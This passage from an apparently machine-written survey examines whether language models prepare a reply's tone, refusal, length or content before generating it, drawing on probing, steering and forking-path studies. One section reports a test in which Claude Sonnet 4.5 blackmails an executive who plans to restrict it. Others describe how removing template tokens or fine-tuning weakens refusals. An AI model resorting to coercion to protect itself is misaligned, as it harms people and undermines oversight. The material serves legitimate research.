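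*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives a clear example of the effect of copies. In a specially designed language model, disabling a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat. Removing the whole direction for that distinction, which also removed the contribution of every unit that carried it, harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. Copies may also be why disabling the sentiment neuron did so little.

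Removing a direction everywhere, as Tigges and colleagues did, should therefore do more damage. Radwan also removed the pleasant–unpleasant axis at every layer and token. The table shows accuracy before and after full removal in all three studies, and the loss from random removal where reported.

| Study and model | Test | Removed from | Accuracy | Random loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges: Pythia-2.8B | Film reviews | All layers | 100% → 62% | under 1 point |
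| Radwan: Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | All layers | 88.0% → 82.5% | 0.15 |
| Radwan: Qwen3-1.7B | SST-2 | All layers | 84.4% → 68.6% | 0.88 |
| Radwan: Qwen3-8B | SST-2 | All layers | 87.6% → 50.5% | 0.08 |
| Khan: Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tweets | One layer | 87.2% → 77.8% | 0.78 |
| Khan: Qwen2.5-3B | Tweets | One layer | 87.5% → 77.8% | 0.46 |
| Khan: Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | One layer | 89.5% → 88.0% | – |
| Khan: Qwen2.5-3B | SST-2 | One layer | 91.0% → 86.8% | – |

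Removal at every layer usually did more harm than removal at one layer, but Llama-3-8B lost only 5.5 points, not much more than the 4.2 that the larger Qwen2.5 model lost on the same kind of review after removal at one layer. Model size alone doesn't explain the losses either, since Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size but lost very different amounts. It would be rash to infer from two small Qwen2.5 models that a much larger model like Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly uses its emotion directions, or from the Claude experiments that the small models must use theirs.

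The large drops also call for caution. About half of the SST-2 reviews are positive, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50%. Qwen3-8B may have fallen to about that level because it could no longer tell the reviews apart, or because the removal pushed it towards one of the two words. Radwan used three random directions per model as controls and did not match the energy of the changes, so the objection to the first Qwen2.5 comparison also applies here.

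A direction can contain information that the model fails to use. Khan and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's own preference for "positive" over "negative" together with the eight emotion scores. For the smaller model, this classifier reached 92.14% accuracy on tweets, compared with 85.88% for one that used only the model's preference. The activations evidently contained information about sentiment that the model's answer did not reflect. However, some of the gain was specific to the tweets. On 20,000 Amazon reviews, the same classifiers' advantage shrank to half a point for the smaller model and became a slight disadvantage for the larger.

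All the removal experiments in the table had the model produce a label, a task that depends directly on the sentiment of the text. Writing a reply involves more than judging sentiment. Radwan found that removing the axis ruined Qwen3-8B's labels, but adding it during writing steered the text of only Llama and Mistral models, not Qwen or Gemma models. A tone direction that a model needs to answer "Is this message angry?" may therefore have much less influence on how it replies to an angry message.

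## The view that the reply is prepared before its first word

On this view, the activations at the last prompt token encode properties of the whole reply, such as its emotional tone, its length or whether it will be a refusal, before the model has produced a word. The view also holds that these properties differ from those of the user's message. Without that difference, a probe that seems to predict a calm reply might only be detecting a calm user.

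The transformer's key-value cache makes such preparation possible. If the middle layers at the last prompt token encode that the reply should be calm, attention can carry this information to a position fifty tokens later. Whether this happens must be tested, and the most useful test cases are those in which the message and the reply differ in tone.

### From the user's full stop to the assistant's colon

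The eight mismatched prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues gave to Claude Sonnet 4.5 are cases of this kind. The emotion readings at the user's full stop correlated only weakly with those at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11), but this doesn't show that the readings at the colon are related to the reply. To test that, the researchers had the model write the first 20 tokens of an answer to each prompt and averaged the emotion readings over those tokens. These averages correlated more strongly with the readings at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the full stop (r = 0.59).

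The measurement covered only twenty tokens of each reply, about a sentence, so the result concerns how replies open. In the reply to a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, those tokens expressed concern and announced a few critical issues. The list of issues and the end of the reply were not measured. The correlation also compares readings with other readings and uses no human judgement of the eight replies.

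The correlation of 0.87 could be high even if nothing at the colon were specific to the prompt. "Loving" and "calm" might always be high in the assistant's turn, and "hostile" always low, whatever the user wrote. If the correlation pools emotions as well as prompts, as it appears to, the colon would then match the reply closely for all eight prompts, and the full stop, which belongs to the user's turn, would match less well. The "loving" reading did rise at the colon every time. One could rule this out by subtracting each emotion's average over the eight prompts at each position and correlating what remains.

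The three correlations also fit together oddly. If they all described the same readings, the share of the variance in the reply that the full stop and the colon jointly explain would be

$$R^2=\frac{0.59^2+0.87^2-2(0.11)(0.59)(0.87)}{1-0.11^2}\approx 1.00 .$$

The 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of emotions than the other two figures, so we should not combine them. Combining them would imply that two readings predict the emotions of sampled text perfectly, which is hard to believe.

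Another experiment suggests why the readings change so much within a few tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each speaker's emotion was assigned independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. This held even when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the directions are not specific to the user or the assistant. The original emotion directions resemble those for the current speaker, and the current speaker changes at the colon after "Assistant".

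The colon may encode only an estimate of the new speaker's emotion, which helps predict that speaker's first words. The researchers describe the directions as local, meaning they follow the emotion of the current or coming phrase. They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues that included hidden and unexpressed emotions. It performed well above chance on held-out dialogues, but in natural documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion. They suggest that a lasting state, if one exists, may be non-linear or stored in the keys and values, where later positions can retrieve it when needed.

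### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Refusals offer a cleaner way to separate message from reply. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones, but they make mistakes in both directions. Llama-3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question about a trading strategy. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used such mistakes to find out what the activations encode at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last prompt token, which comes at the end of the template.

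At each position and layer, they computed the average activation $\mu_{\text{RH}}$ of harmful requests that the model refused and the average $\mu_{\text{AH}}$ of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored the requests on which the model had made a mistake:

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{RH}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{AH}}).$$

A positive score means the activation lies closer to the refused harmful requests. The table shows where most of the mistakes occurred in Llama-2-chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

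| Request | End of the instruction | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | With refused harmful requests | With accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | With accepted harmless requests | With refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the activations group by harmfulness, but a few template tokens later they group by how the model responds. The grouping by response appears in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, and only in later layers in Llama-2.

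The models refused almost everything in two of the three collections, so the accepted and refused harmful requests came largely from different collections. The two groups may therefore differ in topic or severity as well as in the model's response. But the same accepted requests lie on the harmful side at one position and on the harmless side at the other, and a difference between collections would not obviously cause that reversal.

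Zhao and colleagues tested whether the template tokens matter for behaviour by removing the ones after the instruction. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-chat-7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. The removed tokens contain no information about the request, so the result fits the idea that the refusal takes shape while the network processes them. However, the models still refused most harmful requests. A prompt without an opener for the assistant's turn is also unlike the conversations in chat training, and the unfamiliar format may explain some of the drop.

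To test steering, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the average activations at the end of the instruction, and a refusal direction from those at the last prompt token. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama-2 (cosine similarity about 0.1). Yet adding either one made Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction.

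Separating them requires a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to different words. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding a direction that makes the request seem more harmful should change this to "Certainly", while adding one that only favours refusal should not. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction did change answers to "Certainly" and the refusal direction generally did not. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

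This comparison has a flaw, disclosed in the appendix. The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the prompt tokens, including the template. The two interventions therefore differed in position as well as direction. A strong push towards "No" at the last tokens could hide a changed judgement about the request. In a fairer experiment, the researchers computed directions between harmful and harmless requests at several positions and added each to the same tokens before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the most answers in both Qwen2 and Llama-3.

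They also fine-tuned models on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, while the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction stayed almost the same. At the last prompt token, the direction from harmless requests to the harmful ones the model now accepted still caused refusals when added to harmless prompts. Activations at that token can therefore differ along a direction that causes refusal even when the model complies with both requests.

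Refusal is also an unusual reply property because refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and the researchers counted refusals by searching for such phrases. A probe could therefore detect refusal just by detecting that "Sorry" has a high probability as the first token. The results are good evidence that, at least in models of this size, the last prompt token encodes something about the reply that the end of the instruction does not, but they are weak evidence that it encodes anything beyond the reply's opening words.

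### Six properties of replies that do not exist yet

To look further ahead, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, chose properties that the first token should not reveal.

| Property of the reply | Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general question | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
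| Character | Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Chosen answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | A, B, C, D or E |
| Answer confidence | Answer a hard exam question after an analysis | Right or wrong |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether the stance fits the facts |

They excluded stories that named an animal in the first two words, and multiple-choice replies that opened with the answer. Despite its name, "answer confidence" measures whether the answer is correct, not how certain the model says it is.

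The labels came from greedy decoding, so each prompt had one reply and one label. For each property, the researchers trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict the label from the activations. They did this for four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and for their base models, which had not been through chat training.

The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the actual ones in the chat models, and less strongly in the base models. On the four classification tasks, probes for both kinds of model did better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animal, 20% for the chosen option, and 50% for correctness and factual consistency. Very small probes were enough, since performance levelled off at between 8 and 32 hidden units, depending on the property. Length and steps were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the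 animal and the chosen option in later ones. Correctness and factual consistency were about equally readable in all but the first few layers.

The probes also transferred between datasets. Those trained on one collection of maths problems (GSM8K) still predicted the number of steps on another (MATH), and those trained on one set of stories worked on a second set. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance, so the probes had learned more than the quirks of a single dataset. They may still have relied on something both datasets share, such as a tendency for longer maths problems to need more steps.

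Dong and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on some of the length, step and content tasks. Within a family, the larger models' activations predicted the replies better, but size did not explain the differences between families.

Finally, the researchers applied the probes for the animal and for answer correctness at equal intervals through the replies. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as three phases, in which the model outlines the reply, concentrates on local wording and then returns to the larger plan. The rise at the end could occur without a plan, because the growing text narrows the options. For example, one story continues with "a chatty parrot", and the word "chatty" already rules out most animals. The dip is also ambiguous, because activations in mid-reply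 may mostly concern the current phrase while information about the animal stays available in the keys and values from earlier positions, which the researchers did not probe.

### How the probes were selected and what they had to beat

The researchers tried eleven sizes of probe on every layer, which makes 352 combinations in a model with 32 layers, and they report the test scores for the best settings. They had set aside validation data, which would be the right data for choosing the settings, but they don't say that they used it for this. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, warns that choosing the layer on the evaluation data makes probes look better than they are. In that study, layers were chosen using only the training data.

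A rough calculation shows how large this inflation could be. If 352 useless probes each assigned 500 test examples to one of two classes at random, the standard error of each score would be $\sqrt{0.25/500}\approx 2.2$ percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best probe would score about 56 or 57% by luck. Scores from neighbouring layers are strongly related, so the real inflation would be smaller. Selection could therefore explain a result slightly above chance, but could hardly explain strong correlations with reply length.

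A more serious problem is that Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing and not with a text-only baseline. In one of their examples, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a desert, an apartment and "populated areas". Someone who reads the question can predict the model's answer without seeing its activations. A probe that predicts the model's answer may be detecting the answer to the question, which the model could compute without preparing any of the explanation that comes before it. Similarly, a hard medical question may be recognisable as hard, and a broad question tends to get a long reply.

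Greedy decoding makes the difficulty plain. If $F(x)$ is the reply that the model gives to prompt $x$ under greedy decoding and $g$ is the property of interest, the label is

$$g(F(x)),$$

a fixed function of the prompt. Some predictor could therefore compute it from the text alone, and what matters is how well an actual text-only predictor would do. *Why2Speak* trained one on word frequencies, weighted so that rare words count for more. Before the model had written any reasoning, activation probes beat this simple baseline only modestly. After the reasoning, their advantage was substantial. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of upcoming events in stories, likewise requires its probes to beat text-based predictors before it credits them with an advantage.

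*LARFT* (2026), a paper on length instructions, draws the same inference from a successful probe. It takes a high correlation between the activation at the first generated token and the final length as a sign that the model has already decided how much to write. But if a prompt asks for 200 words and the model writes roughly that many, a probe could predict the length by detecting the requested length in the activation.

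Dong and colleagues' scores are also weaker evidence about the last prompt token because of how the team prepared the data. They generated additional examples by cutting replies off several tokens before the revealing word and recording the activations at the cut. They kept each original example and its shortened versions in the same part of the data, so no reply appeared in both training and test sets. But activations at the cut can draw on everything the model has written so far, so any score that includes the shortened replies mixes information available before the reply with information that built up during it. The test at successive positions is somewhat reassuring, because accuracy for the animal and for correctness was already high at the beginning.

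Even taken at face value, the result concerns coarse properties of the reply and doesn't show that its wording is already decided. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, on general text, linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline based only on token frequency.

### Probes against the model's own estimates

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers in tokens before answering. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, even after some worked examples, and most chat models did only slightly better. The probes did far better, so the researchers conclude that the activations encode more about the coming reply than the model can report.

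The comparison favored the probes, which had trained on many replies of known length from the same model, while the chat models were given only an instruction. The chat models also made their estimates in a separate run with a changed prompt, and the researchers compared those estimates with the length of the original reply. Asking for an estimate first may change how much a model writes.

A later study found the opposite gap, with the model's own statements more accurate than a probe. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict which ingredients a model would leave out when it wrote about a dish. It trained the probes on 900 dishes and tested them on 100 others. A linear probe at layer 8 was right 77.4% of the time, while the model's statements about what it would avoid were right 87.8% of the time.

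The probe's 77.4% beats the 65.0% from always giving the more common answer, but it only matches a rule that gives the usual answer for each ingredient regardless of the dish. That rule does well because the model avoids some ingredients more often than others. The probe at layer 8 had no advantage over it. Probes in the middle layers had a modest one, mostly for soy sauce and sugar, whereas the model's own statements beat the rule for four of the five ingredients. Whether activations or self-reports predict a reply better thus seems to depend on the property, and perhaps on how familiar the model is with the unit, since many people say that they avoid sugar but few texts discuss their own length in tokens.

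### Persona vectors and differences between prompts

People who predict the tone of a reply can make a similar mistake. The most direct tool for predicting tone is a persona vector, a direction computed from a model's own replies with and without some trait. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built such vectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, to show people what kind of chatbot their instructions would create. The eight traits included empathy, formality, sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree) and toxicity.

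For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. Combining these with 40 questions gave 400 replies. A third model rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers kept only the replies that matched their system prompts. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, then subtracted the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait. To score a new system prompt, they projected the activation at its final token onto the resulting vector.

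This reading is taken even earlier than the last prompt token, before the user has asked anything. It also uses a direction that was learned from replies and applies it to a token that comes before any reply, so a successful prediction would support the view that the reply is prepared in advance.

To validate the scores, Karny and colleagues had a model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of intensity, and compared each score with the requested level. The requested level and the score shared 73 to 90% of their variance for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. They had chosen the layer for its high average on this same test, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

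The regression compares the scores with the level of empathy requested in the system prompt, and does not include the chatbot's replies. A prompt written to express empathy at level five describes a very caring assistant, and the score shows that the activation follows this description. The scores could therefore correlate with the requested level even if the model ignored its instructions completely.

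A comparison with actual replies could also mislead if the prompts are of very different kinds. In an invented example, three prompts tell the model to be kind, three tell it to be rude, and someone rates the friendliness of the replies from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Readings | Friendliness of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Be kind | 8, 9, 10 | 80, 90, 80 |
| Be rude | 0, 1, 2 | 10, 20, 10 |

Across all six prompts, the correlation between the reading and friendliness is 0.97, but it is exactly zero among the kind prompts alone and among the rude ones alone. The reading therefore identifies only the instruction. A developer could use such a probe to detect that a system prompt will produce a rude chatbot, but not to predict which of two irritated users, writing to the same chatbot under the same instructions, will get the warmer answer. That prediction would require a correlation among prompts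 of the same type.

The user study in the same paper depends on this unresolved point. Eighty participants each designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. For eleven of fifteen traits, their predictions differed significantly from the persona scores, and Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the study treated the scores as the correct answers, and where a participant and a score disagreed, the participant may have been right. They also noticed that shorter system prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, a kind of confound that can make a tone direction measure length.

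Sofroniew and colleagues did compare readings with behaviour, in a test where an AI assistant finds compromising information about an executive who is about to restrict it. They ran six variants of the prompt fifty times each on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The variants that led to more blackmail tended to have a higher "desperate" reading and a lower "calm" reading at the colon after "Assistant". However, the 300 runs provide only six different readings at the colon, because the same prompt always produces the same activation there.

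As expected, steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more frequent, and steering with "calm" made it rarer. But the researchers steered throughout each run, including the long written reasoning before the model acted, so the effect may not have begun at the colon. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of the runs of one scenario, even though the reading at the colon was identical in every run.

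## The view that only the next token is settled

We should expect such variation between runs of the same prompt if processing the prompt settles only the probabilities of the next token. The rest of the reply then depends on tokens the software has not drawn yet.

### A reply as a product of next-token probabilities

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the tokens of a reply. The probability of the whole reply is

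$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This holds for any random sequence, but a language model also computes each factor in a separate step. The final-layer vector at the last prompt token gives the first factor. The software draws $y_1$ from that distribution, appends it and runs the layers for the new position. The final-layer vector at that position gives the second factor. A 200-token reply takes 200 of these vectors, and only the first exists when someone takes a reading before generation.

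In a standard decoder, the first of these vectors can influence the others only through the sampled token, because the network computes no keys or values from the last layer's output. If a researcher replaces that first vector with one from a different prompt and the software still draws the same token, the cached keys and values stay the same, so the probabilities for the rest of the reply do not change.

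A probe on the final-layer vector may still predict later text. The vector is the residual stream after the second-to-last layer plus what the last layer adds, so it can share much of its content with activations that later positions read. The probe might therefore predict the tone of the fifth sentence, even though changing the vector could alter that sentence only by changing the first token.

The cache's contents depend only on the tokens so far, so it does not store a private intention either. If the software overrode the model and wrote "Great" where the model would have written "Sorry", the network would compute the same activations as if the model had produced "Great" itself. Apart from rounding errors, any difference between two replies to the same prompt therefore comes from the sampled tokens.

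### A reply that may or may not turn out warm

Suppose the first token of a reply is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the reply turns out warm with probability 0.95, and after B with probability 0.10. Before the software draws the first token, the chance of a warm reply is

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.10=0.61 .$$

Someone who knows every weight and activation can do no better than to predict "warm" each time, which is right for 61% of replies. Once the first token is known, the best prediction is "warm" after A and "not warm" after B, and it is right with probability

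$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.90=0.93 .$$

No probe could close the gap between 61% and 93% before generation, because the missing information is the outcome of a random draw.

But the 0.61 is fixed, because the prompt and the weights determine every probability used to calculate it. If the chance of warmth after B were 0.93 instead of 0.10, a warm reply would be 94% likely before the first token, even though that token would be just as uncertain. How open the tone is at the start therefore depends on whether the likely first tokens lead to different tones, which we can find out only by sampling.

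### Tokens at which a reply forks

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to measure this and applied it to GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model. They had the model write one answer by greedy decoding. At each token, they listed all the alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and had the model write 30 continuations from each one. They used a second language model to extract the final answer from every continuation. They then weighted these answers by their probabilities to get an outcome distribution for each position, and used a statistical test to look for positions where it changed abruptly. Analysing a single answer took about a million tokens, so they used only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

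One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start, the model's confidence in any one answer was about 40%. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until about the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Some forks occurred at tokens that seem irrelevant to the answer. In one maths problem, the result depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add an unnecessary detail.

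The test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, in 27 to 43% on four tasks with maths or knowledge questions, in 7% of short stories and in none of the answers about coin flips. In six of the seven tasks, then, most answers had no detectable abrupt change. Where the test found none, the model usually favoured one outcome from beginning to end, so the outcome was often predictable from the first token.

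Greedy decoding also passes over many less likely tokens that could have changed the outcome. If each of 50 tokens had a 3% chance of being replaced by one that changes the outcome, a sampled answer would avoid every such replacement only $0.97^{50}\approx22\%$ of the time. Bigelow and colleagues estimated this rate for real answers, and it averaged 13 to 33%, depending on the task. They suggest that people usually plan what they will say to some degree, while language models "truly decide what to say next on the fly".

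With 30 continuations, though, the estimate of a 50% probability has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so some of the movement was probably noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined two newer models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They drew 200 continuations per alternative token, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The curves became smoother as they drew more continuations, except at a few forking points. Differences between independent samples shrank almost exactly with the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would.

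The sharp forks therefore remained when the samples were larger, but much of the movement between them disappeared. A typical token hardly changes which answer the model is likely to reach. The study covered only short multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't show how often the tone of a conversation forks.

High uncertainty about the next token is a poor guide to where a reply could go in different directions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that methods that look for uncertain tokens often pick places where the candidates mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". Similarly, "Sorry" and "Apologies" might be equally likely first words and lead to equally conciliatory replies.

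### When a yes-or-no answer settles

Forking studies ask where the reply will end up. One can also ask which answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open chat model. They asked it whether the sum of four numbers was even and required a five-line response that ended in a verdict. Before each token of the response, they computed the log-odds of the two verdicts as the next piece of text:

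$$\delta_t=\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x,y_{<t})}{P(\text{no}\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Each probability is a product of next-token probabilities, summed over a few phrasings of the verdict. The preference counts as settled at the first position where it matches the eventual verdict, $|\delta_t|$ is at least 2 (about 88% against 12%), and the preference does not flip before the verdict appears.

The researchers also varied the wording and the answer words, and tried a task of judging whether one sum was larger than another. The last column follows from the two averages before it.

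| Task | Verdict appears at token | Tokens between settling and verdict | Preference settles at token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum | 43.1 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| Even sum, new wording | 53.8 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 24.1 |
| Which sum is larger | 36.6 | 31.1 | 5.5 |

In the three even-sum tasks, the preference settled well before the verdict appeared, but only after the model had written more than half of the text leading up to it. That fits a verdict formed during the writing, rather than before the first word or at the word "yes". In the comparison task, the preference settled almost at once. The preference also matched the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong, as it was in eight responses.

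The model's verdicts on the even-sum tasks were all correct, so anyone could have predicted them from the prompt alone by adding the four numbers, some 25 tokens or more before the model's own preference settled. A property of the reply can therefore be perfectly predictable at the last prompt token even if the network has not worked it out there. Likewise, a probe that predicts the tone of a reply from that token does not by itself show that the network has already worked out the tone.

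Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the rest of each response was already determined at every position. They measured probabilities because, as they point out, restarting greedy decoding halfway through reproduces the same ending and so gives no evidence about commitment. Their definition can be applied only in hindsight, because it requires knowing the verdict and whether the preference flips later. Three other small models showed similar leads, and a stricter version of the experiment gave shorter ones.

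A linear regression on the activations predicted $\delta_t$ with a correlation of about 0.95 within the original task, but the correlation dropped to about 0.4 when the team trained the regression on other conditions and applied it to the new wording. Steering the activations shifted $\delta_t$ slightly and did not reliably change the verdict.

### Later words in the middle layers

The architectural argument concerns only the final-layer vector. Activations from lower layers at the same position enter the keys and values, so they could prepare words that come much later. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such words in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" from one layer and inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt. If the model then wrote "New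 York", the activation had carried information about both words.

A prompt made of ten trained vectors instead of real words gave the best results. To test the second word, the researchers also supplied the first, so the model had to produce "York", for example, from "New" and the copied activation. The model's output matched the original second word more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each word from the one before. Copying activations from the middle layers worked best. Copying the last layer's output could not have helped with the second word, because no later position uses it.

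These figures come from favourable text, because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Success also depended on the model's confidence in that token. The method got the following token right 26% of the time when confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%. Later words were thus most readable where the text was predictable, as in the middle of a well-known name. Where two continuations are plausible, the activation might contain traces of both but no information about which one the software will sample.

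An activation can contain information about later words even if the network didn't compute that information to predict them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something at the current position that doesn't help predict the next token but is useful later. Under their breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and this is also useful at later positions. For example, if information about the user's irritation makes "Sorry" a likely first word, it can also keep the third sentence polite, even though the network didn't compute it for that purpose.

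Training can produce pre-caching because the error at a late position also adjusts the computations at earlier ones. If we imagine a separate copy $\theta_i$ of the weights for each position $i$, and $\ell_j$ is the expected prediction error at position $j$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The terms with $j>i$ reward computations at position $i$ that reduce later errors. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, a method they call myopic training, and compared them with ordinary models. The drop in performance measures how much pre-caching contributes.

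They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number $x_n$. Usually it only had to repeat this number, but with probability $p$ it had to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous numbers. Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ doesn't help there, but it saves work later. Even with $p=0.01$, when there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions needs the result, the ordinary model learned to compute it in advance. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

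On natural language, myopic training barely reduced performance in models the size of GPT-2, so breadcrumbs explained most of what later positions used. In Pythia 2.8B, the reduction was no longer negligible. The user's mood hardly helps to predict a piece of formatting such as a channel marker, so if later tokens use a tone representation from the position just before one, it looks more like pre-caching. However, all positions share the same weights, so the network may compute tone there because the same computation helps at other positions.

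### Planning a word and making room for it

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for calling such preparation a plan. They require an internal representation of a later word that causes the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that suits it (backward planning). They criticize Dong and colleagues, whose probes predicted properties of whole replies, for treating a successful probe as evidence of a plan. A probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6, though such a model needs no plan.

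Their simplest test is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that express each feed-forward computation through a small number of active features. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to choose it. Boosting random features had no such benefit. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept all other features fixed, so the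 "accountant" features acted largely through intermediate features that favour one article over the other.

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar mechanism in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models' choice between "a" and "an" depended on a direction in the token embeddings that encodes whether a word starts with a vowel sound. This direction classified "hour" and "university" correctly despite their spelling. Kim and Lee then invented tokens that differed only in their position along this direction, and changing the position changed the article the models chose. Some of the Qwen-3 models that failed are larger than these three, but the translation prompt used with the invented tokens contained the noun, so the models did not have to come up with one.

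These results correct the simplest version of the next-token view, since the probability of the next token can depend on a word the model anticipates after it. But the anticipated word is not settled. If the software draws "a" despite its low probability, "accountant" no longer fits, and the model will probably continue with a word like "bookkeeper".

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and had the models complete the second. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, a good rate given that the best model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. This is forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the models, still steered towards the new rhyme, supply it again. The models reached the new rhyme equally often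 from the original lead-up and from the one written under steering, so the steered lead-up was no better suited to the new rhyme. Some features in the larger models did prepare short phrases such as "in the night", but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

A model can also look back for the rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming word. *Where's the Plan?* tested this by replacing activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models it studied, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activation there changed the rhyme in 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions at the best layer, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In those two models, replacing the activation at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every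 layer, so they evidently kept using that word instead of the rhyme information at the line break.

The user's complaint stays available through attention in the same way. A reply may be calm at its fiftieth token because the network computed a calm tone at the last prompt token, or because it attends to the complaint again at the fiftieth. A probe applied before generation cannot distinguish these cases. Replacing the activations at the last prompt token while forcing the same first reply token could distinguish them, because any remaining change in tone would have to come through the cached keys and values.

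### A compact state for many continuations

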